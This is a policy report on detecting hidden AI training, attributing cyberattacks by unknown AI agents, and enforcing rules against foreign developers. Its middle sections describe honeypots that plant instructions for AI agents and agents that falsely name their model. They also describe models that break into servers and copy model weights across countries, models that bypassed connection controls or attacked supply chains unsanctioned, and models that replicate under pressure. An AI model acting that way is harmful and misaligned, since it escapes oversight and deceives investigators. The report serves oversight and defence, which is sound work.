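Training with less compute is a more basic threat because developers don't have to cheat on size. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 45 MW to train today would take 15 MW next year and 5 MW the year after, even without better chips. Strict rules bring the problem sooner because they prohibit smaller runs. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and 320 H100s could complete a run of about that size in 90 days on less than half a megawatt.

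One reply is that everyone else's training gets cheaper too, so a small hidden project would still be behind the large legal ones. That helps if the worry is a rival gaining a lead, but not if a model above a certain level is dangerous whoever builds it, or if the legal projects have stopped. Governments could also lower the threshold over time, but they would then have to inspect many more harmless users. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that tracking new chips from the factory remains more effective than searching for buildings, because an inspector can count a chip whatever the size of the cluster it later joins. That is a reason to start counting early, before more chips are in unknown hands.

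### How much certainty is enough

No combination of these methods will guarantee that a country has no hidden training site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the nuclear test-ban talks, where governments faced a similar problem. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

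Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a finding from seismology. The invented example with 2,000 sites shows why the choice between three and seven can matter little. With a single method and about 100 alarms, three randomly chosen inspections would find the hidden site about 3% of the time, and seven would find it about 6% of the time. With three independent methods, there would usually be no more than one or two alarms, so either quota would be enough to inspect them all. The site would still escape the 27% of the time when it failed to set off all three alarms, and whether to accept that risk is a political judgment.

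Opponents of a test ban could also use technical doubts selectively. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and critics argued that this possibility alone made a ban unverifiable. Supporters replied that this would be difficult to do and that a country caught doing it would face serious consequences. Daley expects the same dispute over secret training runs, with opponents presenting each imaginable trick as proof that no agreement can work.

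A less demanding standard is to make cheating not worth the risk. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. A 73% chance of detection would deter a government if the penalty were about 1.4 times the gain it hoped for. But a government that expected the first superhuman AI to bring permanent dominance might value that gain so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it.

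Daley argues that data good enough to prove compliance may reveal how fast a laboratory works or which sites serve the military. Governments that fear this restrict access, which creates more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley therefore first requires that monitoring separate proof of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and that the inspected country be able to check what the monitors collect and keep. Daley also wants independent tests of how serious each supposed trick is, and joint trials of the methods before negotiating positions harden. Scientists held such trials for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but these took two decades.

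## Identifying a running system whose operator is unknown

Sometimes the first sign of an unknown system is the harm it causes. For example, a company finds that something has broken into its servers, but nobody knows what it was or who was running it. An official then has to establish whether it is an AI agent, which model it uses, where it runs and who can stop it. In July 2026 Hugging Face could at first establish only that the intruder was an AI agent, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open whether the agent used a hosted model or an open-weight one.

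### Is it an AI agent?

An AI agent can respond sensibly to something unexpected, which an ordinary scripted attack program can't do, and it can respond faster than a person can type. Detecting one therefore requires checking for both understanding and speed. Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe such a test in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a study for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They set up honeypots, decoy servers that look easy to break into, at ten internet addresses. The decoys displayed instructions addressed to a language model, such as a command that worked only with the name of the first US president. A script would ignore these instructions. A person could follow them but would need several seconds to read and type, while the agents Reworr and Volkov built for comparison usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

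The decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents in about three months. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions. By December 2025 the project's dashboard showed 16.6 million attempts, 14 possible agents and three that had also passed the speed test. The 14 came from seven addresses.

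AI hacking is almost certainly more common than these counts suggest. The decoys offered a single kind of remote login, so they mostly attracted attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. Reworr and Volkov also measured the 1.7-second figure on GPT-4o. Newer models that reason before acting can take longer, which would make them look human. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, but that figure doesn't show how many ran autonomous agents.

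Attackers occasionally admit to using AI. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case in which the attacker told negotiators about using frontier models and agent software. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, but the attack's pace supported the claim, since it did about two weeks of human work in less time.

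### Which model is it?

Models differ in how they write, so an investigator can try to identify the model behind an attack by comparing the attacker's text with samples from known models. The victim usually has little text to compare, because the commands and network requests are visible but the agent's instructions and reasoning are not. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) address this with decoy services that require an agent to write. To reach what looks like a set of passwords, the agent has to name its model and then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Software breaks the text into fragments of two to five characters, builds a profile from them and picks the known model with the most similar profile.

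Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack. They also ran six of the models with instructions to give a false name.

| Evidence | Right model, normal runs | Right model, agents told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The name the agent gives | 84–90% | 8% |
| Writing style | 36–54% | 77% |
| Both, trusting any plausible name | 90–92% | 8% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right 7% of the time, so writing style alone does carry information. The 77% comes from an easier test, with one kind of attack that the software had already seen. Accuracy on that test was 81% for the same six models when nobody told them to lie, so lying about its name hardly changes how a model writes. When Pasquini and colleagues ignored names for which they had no writing samples, accuracy with lying agents rose from 8% to 79%. That rule would not catch an agent that used the name of a model for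 which they had samples.

Agents often gave false names without being told to. About a third of the runs included at least one false name, usually that of a retired American model. Thirteen of the 15 models identified themselves at least once as an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 as GPT-4o. An official who trusted the first name in the log would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, and would often have sent the inquiry to Anthropic or OpenAI.

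The older technique of planting instructions for the agent no longer works well for this purpose. In a comparison by Pasquini and colleagues, planted instructions obtained the true model name in none of 30 runs, while the decoy's entry form obtained it in 14 of 15. The agents often reacted to the instructions, which would still reveal that they were agents, but they also recognised the instructions as attempted manipulation.

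A different decoy identified the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, in 92% of runs. It relied on details such as how long the program waits for a slow reply. Identifying the harness doesn't reveal who is using it, but finding the same combination of model and harness in several attacks may help investigators link those attacks.

All these figures come from tests in which the right answer was among the candidates. When it isn't, software that picks the closest match will name the wrong model. Nobody outside OpenAI had writing samples from the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so outsiders could not have included it among the candidates. Methods can also do much worse on new data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that matched models by how they divide text into units. The test worked perfectly during development, but on fresh data it could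 assess only half of the cases, and among those it found only half of the true matches.

An investigator who finds the service behind an agent can query the model directly, but *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a service can fake another model's fingerprint. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that inspect a model's weights are much more reliable than methods that use only its answers. Seizing the server to get the weights could therefore let investigators identify a model when log analysis has failed.

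### The cost of a wrong attribution

Suppose a method identifies the right model 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 14 others. Of every 1,000 attacks, a model that drives 2% would account for 20, and the method would correctly identify 18 of those. It would also wrongly attribute about seven of the other 980 attacks to that model, so its attributions to that model would be right 72% of the time (18 out of 25). At 50% accuracy, they would be right 22% of the time.

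An official who misidentifies a system might have a provider cut off an innocent customer, or accuse a foreign government of something it didn't do, while the real agent keeps running. How strong the evidence must be therefore depends on what the official does next. Asking a developer to search its own records takes little effort and harms nobody. When models were identified by writing style alone, the right one was among the three best matches 54–78% of the time, so asking those three models' developers would often reach the right one. Before ordering a shutdown, the official needs confirmation from the provider's records or from the machine itself.

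### Where does it run?

An attack leaves behind the internet address of the last machine it passed through. Public registers show which company controls that address, and a hosting company can usually link it to a customer account and a payment. Those records can identify the attacker if the machine was rented under a real name, but they lead to another victim if the attacker broke into it. Hugging Face's attacker used many short-lived environments and kept moving its control system between public services, so any one address could soon be out of date.

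An agent can also run in two places, with the harness on one computer and the model in its developer's data centre. In a case Unit 42 investigated in 2026, a hacker in Zhuhai, China, sent orders over Telegram to an agent that used a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own service. Shutting down the hacker's server or closing the DeepSeek account would have stopped the agent, at least until the hacker switched to one of several other models already set up.

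Unit 42 learned all this because the agent, while carrying out an order, mistakenly exposed the hacker's entire home directory to the internet, including session logs, passwords for AI services and lists of targets. Unit 42 identified the model and the harness from the logs, and traced the hacker through aliases and public code. The agent's own attacks all failed, but the hacker stole data from three organisations through manual attacks. Investigators can't count on such mistakes, but agents with broad permissions may make them more often than careful human hackers do.

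### Who can stop it?

A company that serves a model over the internet sees the requests and the account they come from, and can close the account. In the Zhuhai case, before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the hacker.

The best-documented example of provider detection is an espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed on its own service in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not include the evidence. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

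Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a human could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a user. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

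The operators told Claude that they were testing defences for security firms, and they divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Only the sustained pattern of activity revealed them, and a single victim would have seen just its own part of it. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its logs would not have shown any use of other companies' models. Anthropic has continued to publish such cases, though they don't show what share of misuse it catches. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven types of harm between December 2025 and August 2026.

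Detection by providers only works when a provider runs the model. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the model's developer has no account to inspect and no way to intervene.

| How the agent gets its model | Who has records | Who can stop it besides the operator |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own service | The developer | The developer, by closing the account |
| Open weights on rented chips | The hosting company, mainly account and payment data | The hosting company, by ending the rental |
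| Open weights on the operator's own hardware | Only the operator | Whoever can seize the machine or cut its power or connection |
| A copy on a hacked server | Perhaps the server's owner, who doesn't know the attacker | The owner or the hosting company, once somebody tells them |

In the last two cases, identifying the model leads the official only to a developer that can't help. The private hardware can also be small. Some capable open-weight models run on a single Nvidia A100, which draws less power than an electric kettle, so methods for finding data centres would not detect it. The official has to rely on traces at the victim's end, network records and the operator's mistakes.

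### How a system could end up with no operator

An unknown operator can still switch the system off. A system has no operator if nobody can switch it off, or if the only people who could don't know it is running.

The most ordinary reason a running system has no known operator is that someone abandoned it. For example, an employee might set up an agent to act whenever an email arrives, then leave the company while the agent keeps running. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Six business platforms let agents run on such triggers with no human involvement. Four products, including two of those six (IBM watsonx and n8n), had no documented way to stop an agent. The survey did not count abandoned agents. An abandoned agent on a commercial platform still runs under an account, so it should stop when the bill goes unpaid or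 the platform closes the account.

When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses control of the stolen copy, but at first it still has an operator, the thief. The thief can switch that copy off, though perhaps not the copies made from it. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody put it on a public file-sharing network and Meta could not recall it. A model might also steal its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that covered obtaining resources, stealing weights, installing them elsewhere and remaining there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. RepliBench tested each skill separately, so a model never had to do the whole sequence.

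Air and colleagues tested a complete sequence, telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Both copied an open-weight Qwen model, since they have no access to their own weights. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one trial it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

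The servers had simple flaws and no further defences, and the researchers had asked for the copying. Excluding refusals also raises some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 attempts, so its 33% success rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. Outside experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result more as a sign of where hacking tools are going than as AI escaping human control. The distinction may matter less to an official than it seems, because a criminal who releases a self-copying agent may be as unable as anyone else to recall every copy.

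Evidence that models copy themselves unprompted is weaker. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summed up two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Results depend on the setting, however. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. The December finding is also a year old. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, though such attacks are not self-copying.

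Finally, a copy on rented hardware needs money. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, a $20,000 account could keep a model like Qwen3.6-27B running for about 18 months after its owner lost interest. An agent that could open accounts and earn money might last longer. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* notes that models in AISI's controlled tests were getting better at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks. To support itself for months, an agent would have to combine these separate skills reliably without anyone noticing.

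Governments have begun to plan for such systems. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate quotes Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5. He said MI5 needed to consider autonomous systems that may evade human control, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". RAND, a research organisation that studied the problem for the British government, recommended that governments and developers first agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it.

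### Identifiers and customer checks

An identifier would let a victim skip much of this investigation. In the simplest version, an agent identifies itself in the line of text that every browser sends to a website, and its maker publishes the IP addresses it uses. Anyone can copy that text, so in a stronger version the maker also signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a published public key. To be useful to an official, the maker would also need to record which customer was using the agent and how to stop it.

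Few makers do even the simple version. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had stable identifying text and published addresses, and that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. The survey relied on public documents, and only four companies sent substantive comments, so some companies may do more than they publish.

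Makers of AI agents have a commercial reason not to identify them, since a website can block an agent it recognises. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and does not have to obey a website's rules for bots.

Attackers will not sign their requests, so identifiers can expose them only by elimination. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a website in a day and ten are malicious. If one in 30 of the legitimate agents signs its requests, the ten malicious agents are among about 9,700 unsigned ones. If 99% sign, the ten are among about 110. The website still has to distinguish unsigned agents from people.

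Signatures would help more with accidents than with operators who are trying to hide. OpenAI was not trying to hide in July 2026, and signed traffic might have let Hugging Face identify it on the first day. But signing works only if traffic passes through the system that adds the signature, and OpenAI's models had bypassed the controls on their connections.

A permanent identifier raises a serious privacy objection, because different websites could recognise the same person's agent and connect, for example, its visits to a clinic's website and a recruitment site. Using a different identifier for each site would prevent this, and the signer would reveal the customer's identity only under a court order. But the official would then have to wait for the court, and the signer would hold a sensitive record that someone could steal.

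Customer checks put the burden on companies that rent out chips or serve models, so the checks can also cover open-weight models on rented hardware. Honest customers would have to hand over documents, and small hosting companies would probably pay more per customer than large ones. The checks wouldn't cover private hardware or hacked servers, and AISI's results suggest they may become easier for an AI to pass. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for AIs that escape human control and run on their hardware, according to the House of Lords Library. Liability would give those companies a reason to look for such systems, but also to refuse unfamiliar customers or to inspect what customers are running, which many would consider more intrusive than an identity check.

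A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. Nearly all the agents in the survey depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the three companies behind those models already have their customers' account details. A rule requiring those companies to make signing a condition of access for anyone who builds an agent on their models could cover most of the market without collecting much new personal data. It would not cover agents built on open weights, for which officials have the fewest other sources of evidence.

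## Reaching a developer outside the jurisdiction

The developer of a system, once identified, may be in another country. An order from Rome may be legally binding on a company in Hangzhou, but it has no practical force unless the company has something to lose by ignoring it or the official can reach another company that can carry it out.

A foreign developer often has to obey rules in its own country. The official can then ask that country's regulator for help, though the regulator may be guarding against quite different risks. If the developer's country has no AI law, there may be no regulator to ask.

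Some developers ignore foreign orders. A heavier penalty may change the minds of those with customers or property in the country that issued the order, but a developer with nothing there would be no more affected by a fine of €200 million than by one of €20 million.

### What Chinese law requires

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must keep prohibited content out of its answers and, since September 2025, label AI-generated material. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These duties mainly protect the Chinese public and state. The 2023 measures on generative AI don't apply to a service offered only abroad, so a Chinese developer can comply with them while selling Europeans a version that no Chinese regulator has assessed.

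On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could not export six of them at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the six include tools that write and adapt malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. The 17 include the weights, source code and architecture of any large model that meets one of three tests: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the world's top ten on certain measures.

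The compute test would have covered no models at first. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four of these models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The top-ten test could cover many others, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

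| What the developer does with a model that meets a test | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Gives a foreign company the weights or source code | Needs a licence |
| Runs the model on another company's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | May get an automatic licence |
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
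| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

China's proposed export controls would do little for a foreign official worried about safety, because they govern where technology goes rather than what it does. If somebody used a Chinese company's online service to attack a hospital in Lyon, no controlled export would have taken place. Publishing weights would also remain easy. The commerce ministry said that exports with automatic licences could go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

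A temporary duty to register exports has applied since 16 October but doesn't seem to slow companies down much. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

The register could matter more later, because Beijing can use it to see which technology is about to leave the country. A foreign government that wanted a dangerous model held back could at least ask an authority with the power to do it. Chinese companies can't easily escape such a decision by moving. The agent start-up Manus had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* quotes an anonymous source who expects China to adopt the proposals by the end of 2026.

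### Why a claim is not enforcement

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who supplies an AI model or system in the EU, including developers based abroad. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. This gives the AI Office someone to contact. The representative checks that the developer has met its duties, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source developers need a representative only if their model poses systemic risk.

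The representative holds the developer's documents but not its money, and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer. A company that intends to ignore the Act can also choose not to appoint one. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, never appointed the representative that the GDPR requires, and Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* notes that this makes enforcement harder.

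Authorities collect unpaid fines by seizing bank accounts and other property. They can do this, question staff or inspect servers only within their own jurisdiction. Elsewhere they depend on a foreign court, and courts in the United States and Britain have traditionally refused to collect another state's penalties.

### The fines against Clearview

Clearview copies photographs of faces from websites and social media, and sells searches of them to police forces and intelligence agencies. By May 2025 its database held more than 60 billion images. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. Campaigners quoted in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) called the Greek decision historic. France fined it the same amount that October and added €5.2 million in May 2023, as Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon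 Clearview AI* (2023) reports. In September 2024 the Netherlands fined Clearview €30.5 million and, according to Fortune (2024), threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued.

Excluding that last threat, the EU fines total €95.7 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb claimed that Clearview had yet to pay any of them, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*, which would mean regulators had collected nothing in more than three years.

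The orders that came with the fines did not work either. Italy had told Clearview to delete Italians' data, but the data was still on its servers in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian data protection authority, was then working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview officially of the decision. In Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, Clearview's chief legal officer calls the Dutch decision "unenforceable", which has so far proved correct.

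Clearview says it serves only agencies outside the EU, so regulators can't threaten its European sales. But they can punish European customers, as Sweden's data protection authority did in 2021 when it fined the Swedish police for using Clearview.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria. The company's executives could face personal liability and prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A conviction would matter to any executive who wanted to travel in Europe, even if the company owned nothing there.

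In Britain, Clearview is still fighting a £7.5 million fine from May 2022. One tribunal cancelled it in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in 2025. The case had reached the Court of Appeal by October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's arguments that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. A company planning to ignore the order would have little reason to argue that it could be ruinous, so Clearview may take British courts more seriously than it has taken EU regulators.

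A company that hasn't paid a fine may still be within the regulator's reach. Ireland's data protection authority has fined companies about €4.5 billion but received barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years. But many of these companies have large offices in Dublin, so Ireland can seize property there once the appeals end. Italy can't do the same to Clearview, which has no such property there.

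Heavier fines would not solve this problem, because they are no easier to collect from a company without European revenue. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. European Commission guidance puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that size is a stronger threat to companies that do have European revenue.

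### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot about its use of personal data. The chatbot had attracted millions of users within days. The next day, the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores (Reuters, *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*). On 30 January, the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

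The order worked only in part. The app's removal stopped new downloads from the stores, but not use of the service. People who had already downloaded the app could still use it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The website was also still accessible on 30 January, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, although DeepSeek was restricting new accounts because of attacks on its service.

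DeepSeek told the Garante that it had removed the app itself, which a company with no business in Italy would have little reason to do. Italy's competition authority also closed a case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly about false answers. DeepSeek therefore seems to dispute a rule but still want the market, which gives regulators bargaining power that they lack with Clearview.

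The Garante's order covered DeepSeek's chatbot service but not the model behind it. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so an Italian company could run R1 on its own servers. Doing so would have addressed much of the Garante's concern, because users' data would not have had to go to China. It would not address an official's worry about a model's ability to hack.

In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security chose a narrower target and banned DeepSeek technology from federal civilian agencies' IT systems. This order is much easier to enforce because the government controls the computers. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

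### What intermediaries can stop

Apple and Google do business in Italy, so they have reason to obey an Italian order even if DeepSeek does not. Governments may be able to reach other companies in the same way, if those companies supply the developer or connect it to its users.

| Intermediary | What it can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New installations and updates | Installed apps and the website |
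| Internet providers | Ordinary access to a website | Access through a connection abroad |
| Cloud hosts | Models running on their servers | Models on private hardware or with another host |
| Model-sharing platforms | New downloads from the platform | Existing copies and other download sites |
| Payment firms | Subscriptions and other paid access | Free services and downloads |
| Business customers | Use of the model in their own products | Everyone else's use |
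| Chip suppliers | Some future training and expansion | Models that already exist |

Cloud hosts probably offer the fastest way to stop a model that many businesses use. Z.ai sells access to its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. An order to those providers could therefore stop Airbnb's use of these models without China's help.

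Pressure on large hosts can also backfire. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that too much legal risk would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers", as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. OpenAI competes with the Chinese developers, but Ball's point is sound because a small host abroad would be less likely to answer an official's questions.

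Business customers can stop using a model only if they know they are using it. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a firm that buys Anysphere's product may be relying on a Chinese model without knowing it. Pressure through chip suppliers takes the longest to have an effect. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips may delay a Chinese developer's next model, but it does not make models already released, such as R1, any less useful.

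Most of the largest intermediaries are American. A European authority can give orders to their European branches, but it has much less control over what they do elsewhere. US officials can act against the same companies at home, so the US government has more influence over a Chinese model's foreign users than the Italian government or the EU does.

### Copies that nobody can recall

No intermediary can recall a file that people have already downloaded. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares open-weight models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mobile phone mast, because it can pass from one product into another under a new name and nobody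 has to disclose where it came from.

Trade restrictions have not prevented such releases either. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that a user could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

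The committee also cites public reports of attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had downloaded the model, DeepSeek could have done nothing to stop the attacks.

### The case for open release

Any restriction on open-weight models also burdens people who use them honestly. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies argued that open weights strengthen competition. Two days earlier, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The signatories have their own interests, since start-ups want cheap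 models and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. Even so, the survey suggests that a ban would disrupt many ordinary businesses.

Defenders also need these models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model against the July attack that came from Z.ai, the developer whose September release alarmed the House committee. Hugging Face could run the model on its own systems whether or not a foreign company approved of the work.

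A third benefit, which matters most outside the United States, is that users keep a downloaded model even if they lose access to hosted ones. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes how, in June, the US government required licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. A British hospital with a downloaded model would have kept it. The white paper warns that open-weight models are only a partial substitute for frontier AI, and that if Washington asked its allies to give up Chinese open-weight models, the allies' main supply and fallback would both depend on the US government.

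The Atlantic Council concludes that governments should "focus on conduct, not code". That is good advice when investigators can find the person responsible, but it helps less when nobody can identify the attacker. For most models, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the risk of such attacks. The case for open release weakens as models become better at hacking, because attackers can download them as easily as defenders such as banks can.

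### US proposals on Chinese open models

By late November 2026 the United States had imposed few of the many restrictions it had proposed on Chinese models. The Decoder, citing Axios, reported in July that officials had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would make US companies hosting Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the government could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by training their models on American models' answers.

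In November officials were considering a milder plan, under which companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. On 20 November the two House committees published 12 recommendations. The committees want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product and help customers find a renamed copy of Kimi.

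Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that Congress has enacted none of this, and that the committees did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies they examined (Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash).

A complete ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security think procurement rules are more workable, because the government can choose its own suppliers. Such rules would protect American agencies from hidden flaws in Chinese models and make the agencies less dependent on those models. The rules would not have stopped the attacks on South Korean banks,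 because the attacker was not a US government contractor.

### How long a restriction on closed models is useful

Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by restricting a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He based this on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

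The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. The House committee says China's models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example, the Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview, implies a lag of five months, so the two estimates are closer than the committee's wording suggests.

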